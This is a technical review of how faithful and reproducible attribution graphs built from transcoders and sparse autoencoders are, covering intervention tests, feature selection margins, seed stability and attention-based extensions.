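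They then tested pairs of features. They set a feature at layer $i$ to zero, using constrained patching from layer $i$ to layer $i+2$, and recorded the change in each later feature as a fraction of its original activation. The Spearman correlation between this change and the graph's influence from the first feature to the second was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that ordering the pairs by influence also orders them by measured effect. On the three prompts they plotted, few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

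The correlation supports using influence to decide which features to examine, but the test can't detect several kinds of error. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of the change, and a graph that confused excitation with inhibition would score the same. A ranking also doesn't show whether the predicted sizes are right. The measure divides by a feature's original activation, so it can't cover features that were off before the intervention and switched on in response. The pairs also include later features that read the residual stream within the clamped layers or just after them. Direct edges are nearly sure to hold there, which probably raises the correlation.

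### Comparing the two models' responses

A broader test applies the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model, rather than testing individual paths. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both models and disturbed the stream at one token position by changing an upstream feature, adding a vector along a feature's encoder direction, or adding a vector in a random direction. They consider changes to upstream features the most realistic, since random directions may hardly matter to the model and the replacement model is most sensitive along encoder directions.

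At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed run's activations to get each model's response. One layer after the disturbance, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Across different layers and kinds of disturbance, the cosine similarity one layer later was around 0.6 to 0.8 for the 10-million-feature dictionary. These similarities are much higher than the 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured for derivatives, but their figure is for a single MLP's response in all directions, in a different model.

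The cosine and the error are linked. If $\rho$ is the length of the replacement model's response divided by the length of the original's, and the error is relative to the original's squared length, then

$$\text{error} = 1 - 2\rho\cos\theta + \rho^2$$

If the predicted and actual responses have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.8, the error is 0.4. The reported averages are therefore consistent with a predicted response of the right size that points partly in the wrong direction, although a prediction only 0.6 times as long as the actual response would give the same error at that cosine. Predicting no response would give an error of 1.

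Over more layers, the direction of the replacement model's response gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can be badly wrong. If the response grew to three times the true length with the cosine still at 0.8, the error would be 5.2, far worse than predicting no response. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalization, since it no longer scales down a disturbance that lengthens the residual stream.

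Larger dictionaries gave responses that were slightly less accurate in direction and much less accurate in size, which fits the earlier hint that they follow the MLP's derivatives less well. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Their error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but the largest ones accumulated error slightly faster after several layers.

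The successful case studies, in which effects often pass through many layers, seem to conflict with these results, but they use an easier test. They change whole groups of features and check whether others go up or down, and a response can have the predicted sign even when its size is far from the prediction. Ameisen and colleagues describe this validation as very coarse and write that, ideally, one could predict the effect of changing any feature at any layer on any other feature.

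### Strong factors and the best layer

Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the model's answer, so researchers multiply its activation by a negative factor $M$. The change to the stream is proportional to $M-1$, so a factor of −1 has twice the effect of setting the feature to zero, and a factor of −5 has six times the effect. In the acronym example, suppressing the group that promotes A as the second letter had only a minor effect on the output at −1 but a visible one at −5. That group affects the output only through later groups, and it contains one feature, while the corresponding group for D has six.

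Ameisen and colleagues suspect that strong factors are necessary because their interventions capture each mechanism incompletely. The two-layer example shows one way this can happen. If the experimenter clamps only the first layer and removes the feature there, the second layer still adds half of the remaining signal, so the result is 1.5, a drop of 0.75 instead of the full 1.25. A factor of about −0.67 would produce the full drop. Other features with the same role, or a part of the concept that sits in an error node, could require a more negative factor.

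Features capture the mechanism incompletely, which justifies some overcompensation, but multiplying a feature's activation by −5 is still not a normal test. Transcoder activations are never negative, so reversing a feature adds a vector to the residual stream that the feature never writes on real text. The model's reaction may reflect how it handles unusual vectors more than the mechanism it used on the original prompt. A useful control is to apply equally large changes to unrelated features and check that they don't have the same effect. The effect should also grow steadily as the factor moves away from 1, because an effect that appears only at an extreme value may come from disrupting the model's normal computation.

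In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues also tried different end layers for the clamped range and reported the one that suppressed the output most. Varying the end layer was reasonable because the best choice depends on where the later features are, but reporting the largest of many results overstates the typical effect. If an irrelevant intervention had a 5 percent chance of producing a noticeable drop at any one end layer, it would have a 58 percent chance of producing at least one in 17 independent tries. Neighboring layers give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but the bias remains. Hanna and colleagues say they used layers 16 to 21 in their Dallas experiment because that range is late enough for all the features they changed to have an effect.

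### When the next layer selects different features

Edges describe how strongly the active features respond, but an intervention can also change which features are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens. The experiments used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, with one SAE at a given layer and another at the next. The model's own attention and MLP run between the two SAEs, so transcoder error doesn't affect the results.

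Most of these SAEs use TopK, so only the $k$ features with the highest positive encoder scores are active, and each active feature's activation equals its score. Li calls the distance between a feature's score and the cutoff its margin. When an intervention moves a score past the cutoff, the activation jumps, even if the score changed only slightly.

Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature overtakes the second, and the activations change from (5, 3, 0) to (5, 0, 2.9). A graph that includes only the features active beforehand would give (5, 2.8, 0). It would show the second feature weakening slightly, when the third has replaced it.

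In Li's experiments on five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Reducing the feature by 10 percent did so in 19 to 25 percent of cases, and multiplying it by four did so in 95 to 99 percent. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73 to 84 percent of the squared length of the change in activations.

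Li proposes a margin graph, which adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects again. Write $p$ for the scores, $\Delta p$ for their predicted changes, $z$ for the original activations, and $P$ for a mask that keeps only the features active before the intervention. The two predictions are

$$\hat{z}^{\text{standard}} = z + P\,\Delta p, \qquad \hat{z}^{\text{margin}} = \text{TopK}(p + \Delta p)$$

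On one pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M, the median error for zeroing a single feature was 0.739 with the standard graph and 0.121 with the margin graph. Error is the length of the mistake divided by the length of the true change. The margin graph would be exact if the model responded linearly between the two SAEs, so its remaining error comes from the model's nonlinearity. This error grows with the size of the intervention. Removing all 16 active features at once gave an error of 0.670 with the margin graph, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631.

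### More accurate features, less accurate outputs

Better predictions of the features did not give better predictions of the output. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured the change in its preference for the correct verb in subject–verb agreement. Over 4,893 interventions, the results were:

| Prediction | Average error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
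| No change | 0.237 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than assuming the intervention had no effect. The example with three scores shows why. If the second and third features write along perpendicular unit vectors, swapping them changes the SAE's reconstruction by a vector of length about 4.2. If the model's own stream barely moved, the SAE's error must change by nearly the same amount in the opposite direction, so that reconstruction plus error still equals the true activation. Li kept the old error when inserting the new activations, which removed this compensation and left the whole change in the stream. In the public TopK pairs, the entering and leaving features wrote a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's activation, at the median.

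Some of the switching between features therefore reflects how a TopK dictionary describes the stream, not a comparable change inside the model. When feature C switches off, an experimenter should check its score before concluding that a step in the model has failed. If the score has dropped only slightly below the cutoff, the model may have changed very little.

The same problem affects longer chains. When Li passed the predicted change through the features of an SAE at the middle layer before computing the effect on a third layer, the error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Sending the change through both layers in the residual stream, without converting it to features, reduced the error to 0.053. Transcoder graphs should lose less of the change because they approximate only the MLP outputs, but they also assume that the reconstruction errors stay constant,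 and that assumption fails here.

Selection mattered much less in a pair of SAEs that used ReLU. Zeroing a feature switched some other feature on or off in 69 percent of cases, but the switched features accounted for only 5 percent of the change in activations, because a ReLU activation rises gradually from zero. The standard graph's median error was 0.075, and the margin graph lowered it to 0.022. JumpReLU, which Anthropic's CLTs use, falls between the two, because an activation jumps when it crosses its threshold but features don't compete for a fixed number of places. Li didn't test JumpReLU dictionaries, transcoders or CLTs, so the size of the effect in most published attribution graphs is unknown.

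Predicting the new selection can take longer than running the model again. On an A100 GPU, rerunning the model for the 48 interventions at one position took 2.93 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

### Reading a failed or successful intervention

If an experimenter inhibits A and the output barely changes, the graph may be wrong, but it may also be right about the original run. Another pathway may be enough to support the same answer, as in the graph with two routes to "basketball". Features that were off may also switch on and make up for the loss, which Ameisen and colleagues call self-correction. If C normally adds 5 to the output and now adds only 2, a backup feature that adds 3 will hide the loss completely. The graph for the unchanged prompt doesn't show the backup because it was inactive there.

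The experimenter can separate these explanations by measuring the intermediate features. If B weakens but C doesn't, and C has no new source of input, the step from B to C is probably an artifact of the transcoder. If C weakens as predicted and only the output holds steady, the chain is sound up to C, and the experimenter can look next for parallel paths or newly active features. Suppressing both suspected routes at once then tests whether either can support the answer alone. The clamped range also needs checking, because too long a range overwrites the downstream effects the experiment is meant to find.

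A success also has more than one explanation. The output may change because the disturbance was large, or because a direct edge from A to the output bypasses B and C. The best evidence comes from effects that are specific, lie at least two steps away, and appear with moderate factors. A switch to one particular wrong answer is more specific than a general loss of confidence. Even then, the experiment supports only the path it tested. It doesn't show that the graph includes every important path, or that the steps left out don't matter.

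Researchers can also test whether the graph helped them choose the right features to change. In one experiment with their graphs of the image generator FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues tried to overcome the model's color prior, its tendency to give an object a familiar color. They changed either a set of features chosen from the graph, the target feature alone, or a set of the same size chosen because its features tended to be active together. Changing the graph-selected features corrected the color more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing the features chosen by co-activation.

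Annotators compared pairs of images made from the same random seed, one with the intervention and one without it, and did not know which was which. They chose labels from a list fixed in advance. Ten experiments used this procedure. Five had three annotators each, who agreed well, and the other five had only one. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. This guards against reporting only the successes, but it leaves out prompts whose graphs suggested nothing to test.

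## Would another run give the same graph?

If the model, dictionary, prompt and settings stay the same, a second run gives the same graph apart from rounding, because none of the steps is random. At most, a feature whose input is almost exactly at its threshold may appear in one graph and not in the other. The graph can change far more if researchers retrain the transcoder with a different random seed, because two dictionaries trained on the same data often share only a minority of their features. Groups of features usually agree better than single features do.

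### What can vary between runs

| Choice | What it can change | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed or data order | the features themselves | retrain and match the features |
| Dictionary size or type | the features and the number of steps | compare both graphs on the same prompt |
| Pruning threshold | which nodes remain | prune one graph at several thresholds |
| Target token | each node's influence | recompute influence for another token |
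| Sample of prompts | any result pooled over prompts | draw a new sample and repeat |

These tests don't substitute for each other. A graph may barely change with the target token and still look completely different after retraining.

Changing the threshold or the target token takes little compute because the edges between features don't depend on either. The resulting graphs can have low overlap even when the mechanism hasn't changed. For the acronym prompt of Ameisen and colleagues, all 55 nodes left at the default threshold are among the 137 left at 0.90, but they make up only 40 percent of that larger set.

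Yang and colleagues rely on human experts to derive the final circuit from the computed graph, so the circuit might also vary from one expert to another.

### Measures of agreement

Features have no fixed order, so feature 512 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 512 in another, and researchers first have to match them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners. They do this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. The encoder and decoder vectors both matter here because a graph's edges depend on them.

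After matching, the Jaccard overlap compares which nodes or edges two graphs contain:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two graphs with 100 nodes each that have 50 in common score $50/150$, or 0.33.

A rank correlation of influence shows whether the matched nodes have a similar order of importance in both graphs. It leaves out nodes without a match, so it can be high even when the graphs have little in common. The last measure, agreement of predicted effects, compares the two graphs' predictions for the same change to the model, such as weakening one word's embedding. It needs no matching, since both graphs have the same words and output tokens.

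### When one feature splits into two

Suppose the first run's graph has an embedding $E$, two features $F$ and $G$ that get all their input from $E$, and an output $Y$. Feature $F$ contributes 6 to the output and $G$ contributes 4. The second run finds the same $G$ but has two features, $F_1$ and $F_2$, in place of $F$. If $F$ writes along a unit vector $d$, let the new decoder vectors be

$$d_1 = 0.6\,d + 0.8\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.6\,d - 0.8\,u$$

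where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $d$. Both have a cosine of 0.6 with $d$, which is too low to count as a match. But if $F$ has an activation of 6 and the new features each have an activation of 5, the parts along $u$ cancel, and together $F_1$ and $F_2$ write $5d_1 + 5d_2 = 6d$, exactly what $F$ wrote. If the output doesn't read $u$, each of them contributes 3.

| | First run | Second run |
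|---|---|---|
| Influence of each feature | $F$ 0.6, $G$ 0.4 | $G$ 0.4, $F_1$ 0.3, $F_2$ 0.3 |
| Output | 10 | 10 |
| Output with $E$ halved | 5 | 5 |
| Output without $G$ | 6 | 6 |

The graphs share one of four features and two of eight edges, so both Jaccard overlaps are 0.25. With thresholds of zero and no biases, their predictions about $E$ and $G$ are identical.

Pruning reduces the overlap further. The influences in each graph, including 1 for $E$, add up to 2, so the default threshold of 80 percent is 1.6. In the first run, $E$ and $F$ together reach this threshold. In the second, $E$, $G$ and either $F_1$ or $F_2$ are needed. The pruned graphs have no feature in common, and a reader would name $F$ as the most important feature in the first and $G$ in the second. Treating $F_1$ and $F_2$ as a single group before pruning removes the disagreement.

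### Training seeds and sparse autoencoders

Most of the evidence on seeds comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the random starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. Larger SAEs, with 131,000 features, shared 30 percent when trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

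Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one SAE. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap between seeds, while longer training raised it.

Many of the features without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of when it fired. The most similar feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words. A clear label is therefore little evidence that a feature would appear in another run.

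Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to two seeds, which changed both the data samples and the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier GPT-2 studies, which found over 90 percent of features shared, used smaller dictionaries and ReLU instead of TopK. Features can also match because the SAEs shared an initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that it had initialized every SAE in Gemma Scope with the same seed, and they suspect this contributed to another study's good matches between adjacent layers.

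In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears in other SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and took one as the reference. For each of its features, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of them. This is well above 42 percent partly because the encoders didn't have to match, though the model and dictionary size differ too.

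They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. The shares depend on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Nested TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

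In this comparison, the more stable types reconstruct the activations less well. The trade-off isn't strict, because JumpReLU and TopK SAEs with more active features both explained 90.2 percent of the variance, yet 3.8 percent of features were unstable in the JumpReLU SAE and 11.8 percent in the TopK SAE. Longer training didn't remove the instability in TopK SAEs, where the unstable share leveled off at around 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

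### Training seeds and transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same kind of test on transcoders. They trained pairs that differed only in the initialization seed, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with 64 active features per token, and required a cosine above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. The table also counts the neuron features, those that closely copy a single MLP neuron:

| Dictionary size | Shared features | Shared neuron features | Activations from shared features |
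|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

The dictionary grows about thirtyfold from the first row to the last, but the number of shared features only doubles, so their share of the dictionary falls from about 30 percent to 2 percent.

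Most shared features are neuron features, except in the largest dictionary, where slightly less than half are. In the smallest dictionary, over 90 percent of neuron features recur, compared with about 9 percent of other features. In the largest, about 90 percent of neuron features recur, compared with about 1 percent of others. It makes sense that neuron features recur more often, because the model's neurons are the same in every run and both transcoders have the same ones to copy.

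The last column matters most for graphs, because only active features become nodes. Of the 64 features active at a token, about 13 have a counterpart in the other run with 256,000 features, and about 9 with a million. Before pruning, most of a graph's nodes at this layer would therefore have no match in a graph built from a retrained transcoder.

The true disagreement may be smaller, because this test counts a split feature such as $F$ as missing. The counts come from TopK transcoders at a single layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a substantial number of other features also recur in JumpReLU transcoders, but they didn't investigate what those features represent.

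### Translating a graph from one dictionary to another

If features split and merge between runs, a fairer test is to express each feature of one dictionary as a combination of several features in the other. Li did this for the SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, including six pairs of SAEs at layers 3 and 4 trained from different seeds. Here a graph is a table of derivatives from every feature at one layer to every feature at the next,

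$$W = E\,J\,D$$

where $D$ holds the first SAE's decoder vectors, $J$ is the Jacobian of the model between the two layers, and $E$ holds the second SAE's encoder vectors. Call the two runs $A$ and $B$. If one can write $A$'s vectors in terms of $B$'s, as $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$, then substitution gives

$$W_A = E_A\,J\,D_A = N\,(E_B\,J\,D_B)\,M = N\,W_B\,M$$

so $B$'s graph determines $A$'s without any matching of single features. Li fits $M$ and $N$ as sparse maps, in which each vector of $A$ is a positive combination of a few vectors of $B$. In the splitting example, $d = 0.83\,d_1 + 0.83\,d_2$, so a sparse map recovers $F$'s decoder vector exactly. A one-to-one match could use only $d_1$ or $d_2$ and would capture at most $0.6^2$, or 36 percent, of its squared length.

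To score a translation, Li compares the reference graph $W$ with the translated graph $\hat{W}$, adding up over token positions:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert W - \hat{W} \rVert_F^2}{\sum \lVert W \rVert_F^2}$$

A perfect translation scores 1, and a graph with no edges scores 0. The averages over all 30 ordered pairs of seeds were:

| Reference | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All of $A$'s features | one-to-one matching | 0.22 |
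| All of $A$'s features | sparse maps | 0.57 |
| $A$'s active features | sparse maps, using all of $B$'s features | 0.85 |
| $A$'s active features | sparse maps, using only $B$'s active features | 0.47 |

The first two rows use a different reference from the last two, so only scores with the same reference are comparable. One-to-one matching does poorly because a feature rarely corresponds to just one other feature. A single vector was enough for only 20 percent of the decoder vectors.

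The score of 0.47 is closest to what a reader would find when comparing two finished graphs, since those contain only active features. Most of the fall from 0.85 comes from features that narrowly missed being active in $B$. Adding back the tenth of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11 percent. The two runs often contain the same information but represent it with different active features.

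Data order had nearly as large an effect as the seed. When two runs had the same starting weights but a different data order, restricting the graph to active features lowered the score by 0.34, compared with 0.38 for runs with different seeds.

Both graphs in each comparison use the model's own Jacobian $J$, so $J$ can't differ between them. Sparse maps still did better than random maps of the same sparsity for every pair, so the agreement doesn't come from $J$ alone. In a transcoder graph, the learned features also replace the MLPs, which is another way two runs can differ. Li's scores are therefore only a rough guide to how well attribution graphs would transfer.

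### Changing the examples instead of the dictionary

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) kept the dictionary fixed and varied the text used to build the graph. They look for features that can steer Gemma 2 2B away from a behavior such as toxic language or sycophancy (here, agreeing with a view the user has stated). They connect two features in successive SAE layers if both fire on the same text and have decoder vectors that point in similar directions. They then compare examples of the behavior with contrasting examples and keep the 30 edges most specific to the behavior. At each layer, they average the decoder vectors of the features on those edges to get the steering vector.

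They drew two independent samples of examples from the same pools and compared the results:

| | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap (Jaccard) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Node overlap (Jaccard) | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |

With 30 edges in each graph, an overlap of 0.77 means the graphs share 26 edges, and 0.58 means they share 22. The reduction in the behavior was also similar for both samples.

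This overlap shows that the result is stable under resampling, meaning it doesn't depend much on which examples the researchers drew. It doesn't show whether the result would hold across training seeds, because every sample used the same features. The edges also connect features that fire together and point the same way, rather than representing attributions, so the overlap can't be used to estimate the stability of an attribution graph.

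The steering vectors are more stable than the edges partly because each vector is an average of features. Replacing a few of those features changes the average only a little, especially when the method has selected features that point in similar directions. The sycophancy graphs had fewer edges in common than the toxicity graphs, but their steering vectors were more similar.

Stability also depends on using the same kind of examples. When the researchers replaced the contrasting examples with ordinary web text, the edge overlap with the original graph fell to 0.07 for toxicity, although the steering vectors had a cosine of 0.60 and steering still worked. For sycophancy, the two graphs had no edges in common and steering had no effect. The sycophancy examples are multiple-choice questions, so a comparison with ordinary text can't isolate the features specific to sycophancy.

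### Do unstable nodes matter?

A reader who cares about the overall mechanism might accept unstable nodes, because their average effect is small, at least in SAEs. Unstable features fired on 0.18 percent of tokens and stable ones on 0.44 percent, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate. The removed unstable features were active about 1.6 times as often in total, but removing them still damaged both reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing the stable ones did.

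A feature that fails to recur can also reflect real structure in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe points in a plane about equally well, and each run found a different one.

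Similarly, in GPT-2, the unstable features from one seed span nearly the same subspace as those from another. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) also found agreement between groups. It explains a model's choice between two words, such as "bug" and "insect", with groups of related tokens taken from a dictionary's features. A newly trained dictionary recovered 72 to 75 percent of the tokens that two other runs agreed on. The full groups varied, and counting only tokens that two runs already agree on makes a high figure more likely.

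However, attribution graphs describe individual prompts, and an effect that is small on average can be large on a particular prompt. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand contributes little to performance over a large body of text, but it may be the main step when the prompt contains that token.

Knowing that a feature lies in the shared subspace also reveals little about what it represents, because the subspace is so broad. In GPT-2, the unstable features have an effective dimension of 450 to 500, around 60 percent of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

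Effects can also depend on the dictionary. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a study of how models plan poetry, applied one steering procedure to open models with different cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The largest relative increase in the probability of the intended outcome varied by more than six orders of magnitude, and the differences followed the CLT, not the model. Ratios exaggerate these differences, since a 33,860-fold increase brought the probability to only 0.009, but the probabilities themselves were also far apart. Two CLTs from one source gave probabilities of 0.48 to 0.85, while those from another never exceeded 0.000005. Even whether steering appeared to work therefore depended on which CLT was used.

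Whether unstable nodes matter depends on the claim. If a graph supports only the claim that features related to Texas promote "Austin", it doesn't matter that another run splits Texas among different features, as long as the group has the same inputs and effects. A claim that one particular feature detects Texas, or contributes 30 percent of the output, requires that feature to recur. Researchers can test the group claim by retraining the dictionary, grouping the nodes and comparing each group's influence and predicted effects. They should fix the grouping rule before they see the second graph. Otherwise, with hundreds of nodes to choose from, they can probably find some grouping that makes the two graphs agree.

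### Stable graphs can be wrong

Agreement between runs isn't evidence of faithfulness, because every run has the same training objective. Let $g$ be the value that a faithful graph would give for some edge, $b$ an error that the objective causes in every run, and $\eta_r$ an error specific to run $r$. The values from two runs, and the difference between them, are

$$\hat{g}_r = g + b + \eta_r, \qquad \hat{g}_s = g + b + \eta_s, \qquad \hat{g}_r - \hat{g}_s = \eta_r - \eta_s$$

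The shared error $b$ cancels, so comparing runs can't detect it. If the true edge is 0 and three runs give 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, the graphs agree closely but are all wrong by about 4. Averaging over more runs shrinks the $\eta$ terms but leaves $b$ unchanged. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features instead, building SAEs from those that recurred most often across seeds. These SAEs had far fewer unstable features with almost no loss in reconstruction, but any distortion shared by all the original SAEs could recur in them.

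The ReLU SAEs in the earlier table may be an example. They have the most stable features, but their sparsity penalty makes those features fire too weakly whatever the seed. Likewise, if a CLT gets the lowest training loss by skipping an intermediate step, retraining will tend to produce the same shortcut.

Detecting $b$ requires comparing against the original model, for example through an intervention or by comparing Jacobians. Neuron features recur across seeds and account for almost all of the transcoder's Jacobian agreement with the MLP.

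Seed comparisons are still useful for finding features that come mostly from the dictionary. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, few of the features were stable across seeds, yet their automatic descriptions could still score highly. Shi and colleagues cite a similar result, in which SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. In both cases, a researcher who looked only at labels could mistake the features for something the model had learned.

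## What can a graph for one prompt show about other prompts?

An attribution graph can show that a path contributed to the output on its own prompt. It gives little evidence of how often the model uses that path on other prompts, because much of the graph depends on values recorded in a single run. When researchers checked more prompts, some mechanisms recurred across languages and tasks, while others worked only some of the time or only in some models. The replacement model's weights are the same for every prompt, but many of the strongest connections in them have no effect on real text.

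### What ties a graph to its prompt

The local replacement model takes its attention patterns, normalization factors and error vectors from one run, and its graph includes only the features that were active in that run. The tangent to $x^2$ at $x = 3$ illustrates what the Taylor comparison of Ameisen and colleagues implies for other prompts. The tangent, $6x - 9$, is exact at 3 and nearly exact at 3.1, where it gives 9.6 instead of 9.61, but at 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. The formula for the tangent does not show how quickly the error grows, because many other curves have the same value and slope at 3.

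A new prompt usually changes all the recorded values. Suppose a feature on an early word has an activation of 3, and an attention head copies the feature's vector to a later word, where another feature reads it. If the copied vector has a dot product of 5 with the later feature's encoder and the attention weight is 0.8, the edge is $3 \times 5 \times 0.8 = 12$. On a second prompt, the same features may be active at the same strength, but with an attention weight of 0.1 the edge is only 1.5, a change that can't be predicted from the first graph.

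### Where the model attends

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which fixed attention patterns make the graph "essentially useless". One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. A reader couldn't use it to predict which name the model would repeat if the text also mentioned an Uncle Bob.

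Much simpler models with two attention layers and no MLPs repeat names using induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current word. Older methods could reveal this mechanism, so an attribution graph is less informative than they are on this prompt.

The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. When asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features on the tokens just after "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

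Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. A head's attention score depends on the stream $x_q$ at the position that attends (the query) and the stream $x_k$ at the position it may attend to (the key). If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break both streams into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

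$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a'_j\, \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for the head, $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activations and directions of features at the query position, and $a'_j$ and $v_j$ are those at the key position. A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by size. Ge and colleagues had already connected individual features to important attention scores in 2024.

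In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carry "Sally" forward attend both to names in general and specifically to the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the contribution of the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from the attention scores of a selected set of heads, roughly 3 to 10 percent of the total. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending.

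For the multiple-choice question, some attention heads tended to attend to "correct answer" features, especially when the model had to give a letter. Moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. But error nodes hid most of how the model had worked out which option was correct.

Attention can also explain why two prompts with similar features lead to opposite answers. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that decide the answer get strong input from features on "banana", and the small differences between those inputs don't explain the different answers. The difference is that one set of attention heads carries the signal when the color fits the object and another set carries it when the color doesn't. The same heads appeared to distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23, so an ordinary attribution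 graph leaves out the part of this mechanism that recurs across prompts.

One of the extension's main limitations is that it explains attention scores but not the competition between positions, which also affects the attention pattern. With three positions scoring 3, 1 and 1, the first gets 79 percent of the attention. If the second position's score rises to 3, the first position's share falls to 47 percent, although its own score hasn't changed. Researchers still have to look for such competition by hand.

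The other limitation comes from replacing transcoders with SAEs. Distant transcoder features have too many attention routes between them for researchers to calculate each head's share of an edge. Kamath and colleagues therefore put an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. But these edges also pass through the model's own MLPs, so they are no longer linear. The researchers acknowledge that the new graphs could be even more specific to one prompt.

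### Features that other features switch off

A feature can matter because it is inactive. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model doesn't recognize the name, and it apologized that it couldn't find such a person. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

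Their graphs suggest that "can't answer" features are active by default whenever the model replies as an assistant, and that features for familiar names suppress them. For example, suppose a "can't answer" feature gets an input of +6 from features for the assistant's role and −8 from features for Michael Jordan. Its total input is −2, so its activation is zero, and the standard graph leaves out both the feature and the −8 edge that switched it off. The graph would show how the model recalled "basketball" but not why it answered rather than declined.

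The researchers found these features by comparing the two prompts and looking for features active on at least one of them. Choosing such a contrastive pair requires a guess about what matters, and attribution graphs are appealing partly because they don't require one. The dictionary has far too many inactive features to examine individually, so Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive features become active.

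The comparison also helped explain the model's behavior on other names. Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write, but when asked about the less well-known Josh Batson, it said it couldn't confidently name a paper. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active for Karpathy, and none were active for Batson. Activating them for Batson made the model invent an answer, and suppressing them strongly enough for Karpathy made it decline to answer.

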